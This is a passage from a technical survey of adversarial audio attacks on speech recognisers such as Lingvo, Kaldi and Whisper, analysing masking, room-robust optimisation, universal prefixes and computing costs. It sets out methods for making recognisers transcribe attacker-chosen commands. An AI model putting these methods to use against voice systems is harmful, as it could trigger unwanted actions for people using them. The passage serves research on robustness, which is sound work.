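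The full loss is the cross-entropy plus $\alpha\,\ell_\theta$, where the weight $\alpha$ sets how much inaudibility matters. The masking threshold depends only on the original recording, so the attacker computes it once. Each step then adds a Fourier transform of the perturbation and a comparison with the threshold, which take little computation next to the forward and backward pass through the recogniser. Masking increases the total computation mainly because the attack needs more steps.

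Qin and colleagues found it difficult to minimise both terms from the start. A large perturbation would have to fool the recogniser and fall below the masking threshold at the same time, whereas a small one exceeds the threshold by much less. They therefore began with 1,000 steps that ignored masking and capped the size of the perturbation at each sample. They checked the transcript every ten steps and lowered the cap by at least a fifth after each success, much as in the 2018 attack.

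They then removed the cap, switched on the masking penalty and ran another 4,000 steps. Every 20 steps, they checked whether the attack was working and raised $\alpha$ by a fifth if it was. Every 50 steps, they lowered $\alpha$ by a fifth if the attack was failing. The longer interval gave the optimisation time to recover before they relaxed the penalty. The whole schedule takes 5,000 gradient steps and 340 transcriptions, and four fifths of the steps are used to hide a perturbation that already works or nearly works.

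Later work suggests that finding a perturbation and hiding it don't always have to be strictly separate stages. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) applied a masking penalty from the first step of an attack on a recogniser from the open SpeechBrain toolkit. They found a working perturbation in 95.5% of attempts, compared with 94.5% for a version of the 2018 attack. However, they started with a small $\alpha$ and raised it only after a run of successes, so their method also finds a working perturbation before putting much weight on hiding it.

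The results also show that SNR can be a poor predictor of what people hear. The masked perturbations had an average SNR of 7 dB, compared with 23 dB for the study's version of the 2018 attack, so they were much louder. Yet the study's 25 listeners ranked the masked recordings higher for quality.

Qin and colleagues tested their inaudible attack on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings. The target for each recording was a different sentence of about the same length. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 targets exactly when it received the altered files directly. It had transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without error.

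Eighty people recruited online then took listening tests. Asked whether a single recording contained any noise, they said yes for 23% of the masked recordings and 19% of the clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They said yes for 66% of the recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. When listeners heard a masked recording next to the original, they picked out the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The perturbation was therefore hard to notice but not completely inaudible.

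### Optimising over simulated rooms

Neither these masked recordings nor those made with the 2018 attack worked with simulated room echo. A microphone in a room picks up the direct sound followed by reflections from the walls, whose timing depends on the room's size and surfaces and on the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. The room impulse response captures these effects as the signal a microphone would record after a single click. Convolving a recording with this response (adding up delayed and weakened copies of the recording) simulates playing it in that room.

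Qin and colleagues did not assume that the attacker knows the room. They generated 1,000 random room configurations for the attack and another 100 for testing, and looked for a perturbation with a low average loss across rooms:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\bigl[\ell_{\mathrm{net}}(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty<\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the effect of one room, $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of rooms, $y$ is the target and $\ell_{\mathrm{net}}$ is the cross-entropy. This approach is called expectation over transformation, and it came from work on images that had to fool a classifier from many camera angles.

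At each step, Qin and colleagues drew one random room and computed the gradient for that room alone, because computing the exact average would require a pass through the recogniser for every room. A single room's gradient may favour the wrong change for other rooms, but these errors tend to cancel over thousands of steps. $M$ therefore stays at one, but the attack needs more steps to account for the variety of rooms.

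To make the attack work despite room echo, Qin and colleagues first ran 2,000 steps, lowering the loudness cap whenever Lingvo transcribed the target correctly in one random room. They then raised the cap by a fixed amount and ran another 4,000 steps, counting the attack as successful only if Lingvo transcribed the target exactly in each of ten randomly drawn rooms.

The researchers continued from there with the masking penalty to make the result less audible. For 4,000 steps they concentrated on hiding the perturbation and increased $\alpha$ if the attack worked in four of ten random rooms. For the last 6,000 steps they started with a very small $\alpha$ to restore robustness, and increased it only if the attack worked in eight of ten. They kept using the masking threshold of the original recording because the threshold of the version with echo would have changed with every room.

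| Attack on Lingvo | Gradient steps | Exact target in simulated rooms | Noise heard (clean audio in the same test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, no rooms | 1,000 + 4,000 = 5,000 | 0% | 23% (19%) |
| Robust to rooms, two loudness caps | 2,000 + 4,000 = 6,000 | 63% and 65% | 100% (6%) |
| Robust to rooms and masked | 6,000 + 4,000 + 6,000 = 16,000 | 50% | 83% (6%) |

The room tests used 100 recordings. The attack reached its 65% success rate with the higher of the two caps on the perturbation's loudness. Raising the cap improved the success rate slightly and required no additional steps. For comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 31% of clean recordings without error in the same simulated rooms.

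The last 10,000 steps gained less, reducing the share of recordings in which listeners heard noise from 100% to 83% while the success rate fell from 63% to 50%. For 19% of the recordings, the attack never reached eight successful rooms out of ten during this phase. Qin and colleagues don't make clear whether the 50% includes these recordings. If it doesn't, and they all count as failures, the overall success rate is about 40%. The near-inaudible result of 23% applies only to the attack that ignores rooms, and no version achieved both inaudibility and robustness to room echo.

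The step totals exclude the checks for whether the attack has succeeded. In 14,000 of the 16,000 steps, the criterion for success involves ten rooms, so a full check takes ten transcriptions, which Lingvo's decoder produces token by token. Qin and colleagues don't state how often they ran these checks. Checking every twentieth step would take 7,000 transcriptions, and checking every step would take 140,000. At the higher figure, the checks would probably take far longer than computing the gradients.

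An attacker could avoid some of this work by stopping a check once the attack had failed in too many rooms. If the recogniser decodes greedily, one teacher-forced pass per room would also be enough to confirm that it outputs the target.

### Attacks played through real loudspeakers

Qin and colleagues acknowledged that their recordings did not fully work when played aloud. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, had more success with a much easier task. They attacked DeepSpeech by hiding target phrases of two or three words in four-second clips of music. They simulated rooms using 615 impulse responses that other researchers had recorded in real places. They also restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which ordinary loudspeakers and microphones reproduce well, and added random noise during the optimisation.

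Each of the six combinations of clip and target had a perturbation that worked in all ten plays through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, and in all ten over FM radio. The perturbations were loud, with signal-to-noise ratios between 0.2 and 13.4 dB. Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, though none could make out the target phrase.

The attack also worked without simulating the recorded rooms, as long as it kept the frequency limit and the noise. But the SNR for "hello world" fell from 9.3 to −4.2 dB in one clip and from 11.8 to −3.8 dB in the other, so the perturbation was louder than the music. In this experiment, simulating rooms mainly allowed a quieter perturbation.

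Yakura and Sakuma averaged the loss over a fixed number of rooms at each step but did not publish the number, so readers cannot work out how many passes the attack needed. They reported that evaluating one combination took more than 18 hours in a quiet room. That figure covers playing each altered clip aloud ten times, but not the computation that produced the clips. A faster graphics card does not shorten physical tests, because they have to run in real time.

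Two papers report computing times for attacks on Kaldi, which combines a neural network with a separate search for the most likely word sequence. In *IMPERIO* (2019), Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues needed about 80 minutes on a server processor to attack ten seconds of audio using simulated rooms. An earlier attack by most of the same group, without simulated rooms, took less than two minutes on a desktop processor for a file of the same length (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, 2018).

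The later attack took more than forty times as long as the earlier one. Simulating the rooms accounts for only part of the additional time, most of which probably comes from the larger number of gradient steps. The earlier attack used 500 or 1,000 steps. The later one allowed 2,000 rounds, and its published algorithm takes ten steps in each simulated room before drawing another, for a total of up to 20,000 steps.

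The simulation can also take a lot of computation. The 80-minute figure is for impulse responses of 512 samples, which cover only the earliest reflections. With 8,192 samples, about half a second of echo, the calculation took four times as long. In a lab with a reverberation time of 0.65 seconds, the longer responses produced 2 working recordings out of 20, and the shorter ones produced none. With less echo, at 0.42 seconds, the shorter responses produced 5 out of 20 and the longer ones produced 2.

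Masking made the attack less reliable here too. When Schönherr and colleagues added hearing thresholds to the version with short responses, the number of working recordings fell from 5 to 0.

### Which demands multiply the computation

Combining all the requirements in one optimisation reduces the number of steps but not necessarily the computation. Ettenhofer and colleagues replaced Qin and colleagues' separate stages, which took 16,000 steps in total, with a single loop of at least 5,000. But each step processes eight copies of the recording, each in a different simulated room, so the loop needs at least 40,000 forward and backward passes, two and a half times as many as the staged attack. The loop also checks the transcript at every step.

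The loop found a working perturbation in 76.5% of attempts. It always succeeded when the target was "Please open the door" but only half the time when the target was a sentence of eight words. The recordings almost never worked in a real office. Ettenhofer and colleagues got exact transcripts there only after they matched the simulated echo to that office and used the short target, and then in only 8.4% of plays.

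The attack also succeeded more often when it used a wider variety of simulated rooms. When it drew from a fixed pool of 32 rooms, at most 18% of the transcripts in new simulated rooms matched the attacker's target. A pool of 128 raised this to between 46% and 48%, and generating new rooms at every step raised it to 86%. More variety does not require more passes through the recogniser, and an attacker can simulate a large pool once and reuse it for every recording.

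Masking therefore increases $K$, the number of steps, but barely changes the computation per step. Making the attack robust to room echo can increase $K$, $M$ and the number of checks. These increases multiply if the attack averages over several rooms at every step and also needs more steps to find a perturbation that works in all of them.

Faster methods usually drop the requirements for inaudibility and room echo. The fastest attacks on DeepSpeech feed the altered file directly into the recogniser and limit the perturbation's amplitude instead of modelling hearing.

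An attacker who computes one reusable perturbation in advance cannot keep it below the masking threshold of speech that nobody has spoken yet, because each recording has its own threshold. The attacker can still include simulated rooms in the offline computation, since they don't depend on the recording, and some attacks with reusable prefixes do this.

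## Attacks computed separately for each recording on Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. It was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings and coped well with accents and background noise. By the end of October, Olivier and Raj had shown that this robustness did not extend to adversarial perturbations. They could ruin Whisper's transcripts, or make it output a sentence of their choice, with perturbations they reported as 35–45 dB. Both attacks were white-box and fed the altered file directly into the model. The untargeted attack was PGD, and the targeted one adapted Carlini and Wagner's procedure, which lowers the limit on the perturbation's loudness as it runs.

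### Two minutes or twenty-five

Olivier and Raj timed both attacks on Whisper medium, the second-largest version, using one A100, a data-centre graphics card. The untargeted attack took 200 steps and about 2 minutes per recording. The targeted attack took up to 2,000 steps and about 25 minutes. Dividing gives the time per step:

$$\frac{120\ \text{s}}{200}=0.6\ \text{s}\qquad\qquad\frac{1{,}500\ \text{s}}{2{,}000}=0.75\ \text{s}$$

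The targeted attack therefore takes 12.5 times as long, mainly because it runs ten times as many steps. Each step is also a quarter slower. Both times are rounded, and the steps in any run that stopped before step 2,000 would have been slower than calculated here.

Most of the speedup since 2018 also comes from running fewer steps. Carlini and Wagner's attack took an hour for 5,000 steps, or 0.72 seconds per step. That is almost the same as on Whisper medium, although the A100 is a much faster card than theirs and Whisper is a much larger model. Cutting the steps from 5,000 to 2,000 would by itself reduce an hour to 24 minutes.

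The extra 0.15 seconds in each targeted step probably comes from checking whether the attack has succeeded. Olivier and Raj decoded the altered recording with Whisper after every step but did not time this separately. Zhou and colleagues measured greedy decoding with Whisper large-v3 at 182 tokens per second on a newer card, or about 27 tokens in 0.15 seconds, which is enough for a short sentence. If the checks account for the whole difference, they took five of the 25 minutes, and checking only every tenth step would have saved four and a half minutes.

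### What one step involves

Olivier and Raj published only total times, so any breakdown of the 0.6 seconds has to come from Whisper's design. The table below gives the number of arithmetic operations in the encoder for one gradient step, calculated from the layer counts and widths that Radford and colleagues list for each version. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations.

| Version | Parameters | Encoder layers | Width | Forward pass (billion operations) | Forward and backward pass (billion operations) |
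|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 4 | 384 | 35 | 84 |
| Base | 74 million | 6 | 512 | 84 | 196 |
| Small | 244 million | 12 | 768 | 338 | 758 |
| Medium | 769 million | 24 | 1,024 | 1,130 | 2,480 |
| Large | 1,550 million | 32 | 1,280 | 2,260 | 4,880 |

The decoder adds roughly 15% to the arithmetic in a forward pass. Most of this comes from preparing the encoder's 1,500 output vectors for cross-attention, which every decoder layer does separately, and very little from processing the target sentence. A longer target therefore hardly increases the arithmetic in each step of the attack, though it may well increase the number of steps.

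A step on the large model takes 58 times as much arithmetic as one on the tiny model, but probably less than 58 times as long. Nvidia rates the A100 at 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit precision. At that speed, a full gradient step on Whisper medium would take about 0.15 seconds, a quarter of the 0.6 seconds that Olivier and Raj's figures imply. Programs rarely reach a card's rated speed, and some time goes into moving data and starting each operation. A better implementation might shorten the attack considerably without changing the method.

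Every figure in the table assumes a full 30-second window, however short the recording. *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently* (2026), a study of ways to run Whisper with less computation, notes that fifteen seconds of audio would fill only 750 encoder positions without padding. Halving the number of positions halves the arithmetic in most of the matrix multiplications and quarters the arithmetic for comparing positions in self-attention. Whisper medium's encoder would need 55% less arithmetic in total.

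A measurement on mobile hardware supports this estimate. *NPUsper* (2026), a paper on a system for running Whisper on phones, reports that padding a clip of about nine seconds to the full window made encoding 3.8 times slower, with the padded clip taking about 720 milliseconds. The same arithmetic gives a factor between 3.8 and 4.6, depending on the version of Whisper.

An attacker might therefore want to leave out the padding. *Moonshine* (2024), which introduces a recogniser for short inputs, points out that Whisper's architecture allows this. However, Whisper's transcripts get worse without padding because its training segments were all 30 seconds long. If the attacker optimises on unpadded audio and the victim pads its input as usual, self-attention also mixes the silent positions into the vectors for the speech, so the encoder's output differs from the one the attacker optimised against.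 Neither study tested whether the perturbation would still work or whether the attacker would need a few final steps with the padding restored.

### Why the first token was hard to move

Carlini and Wagner's attack did not work well on Whisper without modification. Olivier and Raj found that the first token of the target was much harder to produce than the later ones. Four years later, Liu and colleagues observed the same thing when they computed universal prefixes for Whisper.

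Olivier and Raj did not explain the difficulty, but teacher forcing is a likely reason. Attacks on Whisper still use it to compute gradients, as in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), which tests whether audio compression protects recognisers. When the decoder predicts the third token of "open the door", teacher forcing has already supplied "open the". A decoder trained on a lot of text will give "door" a fairly high probability after those words, even if the audio supports it only weakly. The first token has only the instruction tokens before it, so the perturbation alone has to outweigh the sound of the word the speaker actually said.

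A wrong first token also does more damage than a later error. The teacher-forced loss doesn't reflect this, because it scores every later token as if the first had been right.

The same mismatch causes problems outside attacks, where researchers call it exposure bias. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) measured it in a model that removes noise from speech. All the quality scores dropped considerably when the model used its own earlier output instead of the correct tokens.

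Olivier and Raj's remedy was to give the first token more weight in the loss. Apart from any overall scaling, a loss of this kind has the form

$$L_\lambda=\lambda\,\ell_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n}\ell_i,\qquad \ell_i=-\ln P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\,x+\delta),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the target tokens and $\lambda$ is greater than one. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the ordinary teacher-forced loss.

This example uses invented probabilities and ignores the end-of-text token. The speaker's sentence begins with "he", and the attacker wants Whisper to transcribe it as "open the door". The attacker is comparing two equally loud perturbations. Under perturbation A, Whisper gives "he" a probability of 0.60 as the first word.

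| | P("open") | P("the") after "open" | P("door") after "open the" | Ordinary loss | Loss with $\lambda=3$ | Greedy transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 3.71 | begins with "he" |
| Perturbation B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.62 | 2.82 | "open the door" |

A has a lower ordinary loss than B, although A fails and B succeeds. Tripling the weight on the first token gives B the lower loss. B's later tokens are less probable than A's, but greedy decoding still selects each of them as long as it is more probable than any alternative.

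Cross-entropy produces its strongest gradients for tokens with low probability, so the ordinary loss already pushes up the probability of an unlikely first token. Extra weight on that token matters when no perturbation within the loudness limit can make every token likely at once, and the attack must compromise between them. Too large a weight would produce a correct first word followed by the wrong text.

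The change adds no measurable time to a step, because the same teacher-forced pass produces all the $\ell_i$ and the only extra work is multiplying one of them by a constant. Any saving comes from needing fewer steps or from succeeding on recordings where the unmodified attack would have used all its allowed steps and failed.

Other attacks exploit the influence of early tokens. According to Liu and colleagues, sound at the very start of the input disproportionately affects the first tokens, and the decoder's tendency to produce plausible text carries that effect into later tokens. Some universal prefixes make Whisper output nothing by targeting the end-of-text token alone, which is the shortest possible target.

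### Results by model size

The untargeted attack worked on every size of Whisper. The targeted attack was less reliable, with success rates between 53% and 100% depending on the version. Olivier and Raj required an SNR of at least 30 dB for success, but the average was 29.5 dB on medium and 26.6 dB on large, so these averages must include some perturbations louder than the threshold allows. Either the averages cover failed attempts as well, or some of the counted successes were too loud.

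In both cases, the abstract's range of 35–45 dB does not apply to targeted attacks on the two biggest models. At 26.6 dB, the perturbation has about 1/20 of the speech's amplitude, compared with between 1/50 and 1/180 at 35–45 dB. Olivier and Raj roughly estimated in their earlier comparison of architectures that noise becomes imperceptible at 30–40 dB, so listeners might notice many of the perturbations for the large model.

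The samples were small too, with 75 recordings in one case and 17 in another. A success rate of 53% could mean 40 out of 75 or 9 out of 17, and the latter is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 74% (a 95% confidence interval). Even 17 successes out of 17 would be compatible with a true rate of 82%. Differences between versions of Whisper may therefore be partly chance. Computing time limits the sample size, because attacking 75 recordings takes 31 hours on one A100 if each attack takes 25 minutes.

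Failed attempts also increase the computing time per success, because an attempt that never finds a working perturbation runs all of its steps. An attack that takes 25 minutes per attempt and succeeds 53% of the time takes an average of 47 minutes per success.

Whisper was harder to attack than the transformer encoder-decoder in Olivier and Raj's earlier study, where the targeted attack always succeeded, with an average SNR of 37 dB. Judging by average SNR, the perturbations on Whisper medium had about 2.4 times the amplitude of those in the earlier study, and those on Whisper large about 3.3 times. Model size and the amount of training data may explain this better than model type, since both are transformers with attention decoders. The earlier attack was also allowed up to 5,000 steps, compared with 2,000 on Whisper, and a run that succeeds late has few steps left for lowering the loudness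 limit.

In the earlier study, Olivier and Raj also suggested that encoder-decoders resisted attack better than encoders alone because they are deeper, which makes gradients less informative. They noted that Carlini and Wagner's procedure is particularly good at overcoming this problem, which would explain why it succeeded on the transformer encoder-decoder when PGD did comparatively little damage. If they are right, attacking the large version of Whisper, which has 32 encoder and 32 decoder layers, should take more steps as well as more arithmetic per step. Liu and colleagues' targeted prefixes were also least successful on the largest version, large-v3, where they worked on 84% of recordings, compared with at least 95% on each of the other five versions tested.

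### Thirty steps against the language detector

In Olivier and Raj's study, the attack that takes the least computation targets Whisper's language detection rather than specific words. Before a multilingual version of Whisper writes text, it predicts a token for the language of the recording, choosing from 99 possibilities in the original models. That token then becomes part of the context for everything the decoder writes. In only 30 steps, Olivier and Raj computed perturbations that made Whisper choose the wrong language, which was enough to badly damage the transcript.

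Thirty steps would take an estimated 18 seconds on Whisper medium, assuming the untargeted attack's 0.6 seconds per step. This has to be estimated because the published times are for the untargeted and targeted attacks. It would be about a seventh of the untargeted attack's time and less than an eightieth of the targeted attack's.

The saving comes from the objective. Each gradient still has to pass through the whole encoder, so a step takes nearly as much arithmetic as before. But the loss has only one term:

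$$L_{\text{lang}}=-\ln P(\text{wrong language}\mid \text{start token},\,x+\delta)$$

Only the fixed start token precedes the prediction, so teacher forcing and free decoding give the same probability. One decoder pass shows whether the attack has succeeded, and later tokens cannot make it fail. The attacker also has far fewer alternatives to overcome than when targeting a word, which must outscore tens of thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary.

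In exchange, the attacker can't control the words in the transcript, because the attack targets only the language token. It also requires the recogniser to detect the language, so operators can prevent it by specifying the language in advance. It doesn't work on Whisper's English-only versions, which don't choose a language. Ordinary untargeted attacks still work in both cases.

### A claim of 35 dB within a minute

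*Decoding Deception* (Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) reports much shorter times than Olivier and Raj, with whom it compares its results directly. It gives less than 10 seconds for an untargeted attack and 5–10 minutes for a targeted one. Its abstract says that impactful adversarial examples can be generated at an SNR of 35 dB within a minute, but the detailed results do not support that combination of impact, SNR and speed, at least for Whisper.

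The fast attack, FGSM, takes a single gradient step. Aravindhan G and colleagues tested it on LibriSpeech with Whisper tiny and distil-large-v3, a compressed version of Whisper large-v3 that keeps the full encoder but has fewer decoder layers.

| Listed SNR | WER, Whisper tiny (5.60% without attack) | WER, distil-large-v3 (2.10% without attack) |
|---|---|---|
| 34.8 dB | 5.66% | 2.77% |
| 25.3 dB | 10.25% | 3.83% |
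| 19.2 dB | 26.74% | 6.37% |
| 14.8 dB (tiny), 10.8 dB (distil-large-v3) | 64.80% | 37.72% |

At about 35 dB, the attack adds six errors per 10,000 words on Whisper tiny and 67 on distil-large-v3. It causes serious damage only when the perturbation is far louder. The paper's text gives a WER of at least 45% at 25 dB, but its results at that level are 10% and 4%.

The larger perturbations were probably louder than the listed SNRs suggest. FGSM changes every value by exactly the limit $\epsilon$, so multiplying $\epsilon$ by ten should lower the SNR by 20 dB. In these results, it falls by only 9.5 dB when $\epsilon$ rises from 0.001 to 0.01. For a separate experiment, the same paper lists an SNR of 14.8 dB for Whisper at 0.01, exactly 20 dB below the value at 0.001.

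For Whisper, the attack also changed the spectrogram instead of the waveform. An attacker who can only supply audio would still need to find a sound that produces the altered spectrogram. Olivier and Raj's perturbations are already sounds, so the two sets of results are for different tasks.

The targeted attack used 350 steps of PGD and took 5–10 minutes, or about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per step. Each step was slower than Olivier and Raj's 0.75 seconds, so the attack's shorter total time comes entirely from taking about a sixth as many steps. Aravindhan G and colleagues do not name their hardware, so the times per step are weak evidence about the method itself.

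The published examples suggest that the lower step count came with louder perturbations or easier targets. Changing "call 911" to "call 999" after "Okay Google" gave an SNR of 31 dB, and changing "Hey Alexa" to "Hey Roger" gave 30 dB. Replacing an eight-word sentence with "Google cancel my schedule" gave only 15 dB. The paper does not give a success rate for targeted attacks, and a handful of examples is too few to establish one.

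### Newer timings

More recent experiments confirm that an untargeted attack on a smaller version of Whisper can take seconds. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on Whisper small, each with 50 update steps. One of these, PGD, raised the word error rate on LibriSpeech from 4.8% to 61%.

Adding momentum, which combines each gradient with a running average of earlier ones, raised the WER to 78% without requiring more gradients. A further refinement raised it only to 79%, though it normally computes several extra gradients around the current point at each step. The researchers tuned each attack separately within the same limits on sound quality, so the attacks may have differed in loudness.

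Liao and colleagues' own attack took about 10 seconds per recording on an L20 graphics card, or 0.2 seconds per step. It changes an abstract representation of the speech and uses a second neural network, called a vocoder, to turn the result back into sound, so every gradient must pass through the vocoder as well as Whisper. On undefended Whisper small, the attack reached 75%, slightly less than the simpler momentum attack, but the vocoder helped a great deal against defended models.

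*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes an untargeted attack that computes gradients through several speech encoders, including Whisper's, and skips the decoder. The attack raised Whisper's word error rate above 100% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 16–18 dB. The paper reports 21.8 seconds of computing per second of audio for 500 steps. At that rate, a seven-second recording would take about two and a half minutes, or 0.3 seconds per step. Time per second of audio can be misleading for Whisper, however, because it processes audio in fixed 30-second windows.

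| Attack | Model in the gradient calculation | Steps | Time per recording | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivier and Raj, untargeted | Whisper medium | 200 | 2 min | 0.6 s |
| Olivier and Raj, targeted | Whisper medium | up to 2,000 | 25 min | 0.75 s |
| Aravindhan G and colleagues, targeted | distil-large-v3 in the published examples | 350 | 5–10 min | 0.9–1.7 s |
| Liao and colleagues, untargeted | Whisper small and a vocoder | 50 | 10 s | 0.2 s |
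| Zhang and colleagues, untargeted (seven-second clip) | several encoders | 500 | 2.5 min | 0.3 s |

Some targeted attacks still take hours on newer hardware. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) reports that computing one perturbation that works through a loudspeaker took between 1 and 11.5 hours. Like Whisper, Wav2Vec is a transformer, but it uses CTC and has no autoregressive decoder. The attack simulates rooms and playback equipment and tries to hide the perturbation from listeners. Putting more weight on hiding it required many more iterations, much as in Qin and colleagues' attack on Lingvo.

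None of these studies reports how long it takes to make Whisper large-v3 output an exact target sentence. Scaling up Olivier and Raj's 25 minutes for medium gives a rough estimate. The large model needs about twice as much arithmetic per step, so 2,000 steps on an A100 would take around 50 minutes if arithmetic determined the running time. If the time spent launching operations one after another determined it instead, the running time would grow in proportion to the number of layers, which rises from 24 to 32, and the attack would take about 33 minutes. Both estimates assume that 2,000 steps are enough.

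The decoder may account for a substantial part of these times even though it does little of the arithmetic. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025), 1,000 iterations took 7 minutes 28 seconds through a complete audio language model and 2 minutes 2 seconds through its encoder alone. The text-producing part of that model is much larger than Whisper's decoder, so an attack on Whisper would save less time by leaving out the decoder.

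## One sound reused on every recording: universal perturbations and prefixes

Olivier and Raj's targeted attack on Whisper medium took about 25 minutes per recording. A universal perturbation is optimised once over many training recordings, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat the optimisation for each new recording. It could also be used against live speech, because the sound is ready before anyone speaks.

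Lu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, tested whether one stored sound could make a recogniser output the same chosen text whatever the speaker said. For a sound played before the speech, they solved

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} L\bigl(f(\delta\oplus x),\,y'\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty<\epsilon .$$

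The symbol $\oplus$ denotes joining the perturbation $\delta$ to the front of the recording $x$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, and $y'$ is the target text. The sum is the main difference from an attack on a single recording. A change to $\delta$ that helps on one recording but hurts on the others tends to cancel out, so only changes that work across recordings accumulate.

Training on many recordings was necessary. Lu and colleagues also optimised five perturbations on one recording each to make an attention-based recogniser output an empty transcript. On other people's recordings, they succeeded an average of 0.7% of the time in one test set and 2.7% in another.

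### Three recognisers with the same type of encoder

The study compared three small recognisers of 9 to 10 million parameters, trained on the LibriSpeech audiobook corpus. All three used a Conformer encoder, which combines self-attention with convolutions over neighbouring frames. They differed mainly in how they turned the encoder's output into text.

One was a CTC model. Another, LAS ("Listen, Attend and Spell"), was an attention-based encoder-decoder like Whisper, but with a recurrent decoder. The third was an RNN-T (recurrent neural network transducer), which goes through the encoder's frames in order and at each frame either outputs a token or moves on to the next frame. Its choice depends on the tokens it has already produced, as in an attention decoder, but it has to pass through every frame before it can finish, as a CTC model does.

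Lu and colleagues either added each four-second perturbation to the first four seconds of the speech or played it before the speech as a prefix. They counted a success only if the transcript matched the target exactly. The ranges below cover LibriSpeech's easier and harder test sets.

| Target and form of attack | LAS (attention) | RNN-T | CTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thank you", prefix | 99.9% | 36–38% | under 0.1% |
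| "thank you", added to the speech | 98.7–99.5% | 1.9–2.8% | 0% |
| Empty transcript, prefix | 99.4–99.5% | 41–47% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Empty transcript, added to the speech | 99.4–99.7% | 15–19% | 3.3–4.8% |

The attention model, LAS, was also the easiest to fool with a quiet prefix. Its "thank you" prefix peaked about 23 dB below the speech, at roughly a fifteenth of the speech's amplitude. The equivalent prefix for RNN-T was about as loud as the speech and still failed on most recordings. The study did not try to make the prefixes quiet, and its amplitude limit $\epsilon$ allowed the full range of a 16-bit audio file.

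Lu and colleagues explain the weakness of LAS with a map of its attention weights for one attacked recording. Almost all the weight fell on the opening of the recording, and the decoder output the target and then the end-of-text token without attending to the rest of the speech. An attention decoder can do this because nothing forces it to cover the whole recording before it stops. The map comes from an attack that added the perturbation to the speech, so it is only indirect evidence about prefixes.

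LAS was sensitive to anything unusual at the start of a recording. Four seconds of pure silence before the speech raised its word error rate on the easier test set from 4.9% to 11.9%. The same silence raised RNN-T's rate from 2.6% to 4.5% and left the CTC model's unchanged at 3.6%.

RNN-T resisted added perturbations mainly on long recordings. Attack success dropped sharply once the speech lasted longer than the four seconds the perturbation covered, because the decoder then had to process frames of clean speech. A prefix worked about equally well on recordings of any length. Lu and colleagues suggest that the prefix puts the decoder's recurrent memory into a bad state, which disrupts everything that follows.

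The CTC model's output layer has no such memory, so a wrong symbol at the start doesn't cause another one later. In principle a prefix could still affect later frames through the encoder's self-attention. This optimisation didn't find such a prefix, but one may still exist.

CTC's resistance also applies only to targeted attacks. When Lu and colleagues trained untargeted universal perturbations, the CTC model did worst of the three, with word error rates of 106% and 121% on the two test sets, compared with 76% and 101% for LAS. An untargeted attack can succeed by corrupting many frames separately, without making the decoder stop early.

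The earliest universal attack on a speech recogniser was untargeted. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) went through 5,000 recordings one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed on a recording, they added a small change that made the perturbation work there, then cut the total back to the loudness limit. The resulting nine-second sound changed at least half the characters in DeepSpeech's transcript for 89% of new recordings, and it peaked 32 dB below the speech.

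### Long targets

A prefix that forces "thank you" almost every time might suggest that any sentence would do. On LAS, success collapsed as the target grew longer:

| Target for the LAS prefix | Words | Success |
|---|---|---|
| "hello" | 1 | 99.8–100% |
| "thank you" | 2 | 99.9% |
| "carpe diem" | 2 | 92–96% |
| "to be or not to be" | 6 | 67–72% |
| the same line continued to "that is the question" | 10 | 1.6–2.0% |
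| a sentence about Sisyphus | 26 | 0% |

Rare words also made the task harder, so the Latin phrase did worse than "thank you". Lu and colleagues noticed that their perturbations contained sounds resembling the target's pronunciation. If a prefix works partly by imitating speech, four seconds may be too short to contain a 26-word sentence, however the prefix is trained. They did not test longer perturbations, so the collapse could reflect the short duration as well as the difficulty of making a decoder output a long text.

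### How many recordings repay the training

Suppose that training a universal perturbation takes $T$ passes of one recording forwards and backwards through the model, and that attacking a recording separately takes $K$ passes. If using the stored sound requires no further passes, the two methods break even at

$$N^{*}=\frac{T}{K}$$

recordings. Lu and colleagues trained with batches of 1,024 recordings and kept the step size constant for the first 50,000 steps before reducing it. They don't give the total number of steps, so 50,000 is a minimum. With the 5,000 steps that Carlini and Wagner allowed for each recording, the calculation is

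$$T\ge 50{,}000\times 1{,}024=51{,}200{,}000,\qquad N^{*}\ge\frac{51{,}200{,}000}{5{,}000}=10{,}240 .$$

The universal perturbation therefore saves passes only for an attacker with more than about ten thousand recordings.

This calculation counts passes, not time. A batch of 1,024 uses far more of a processor's capacity than a single recording does, so each pass probably takes much less time. Carlini and Wagner got a large speedup from batches of only ten. The models also differ in size, and Lu and colleagues don't publish a running time.

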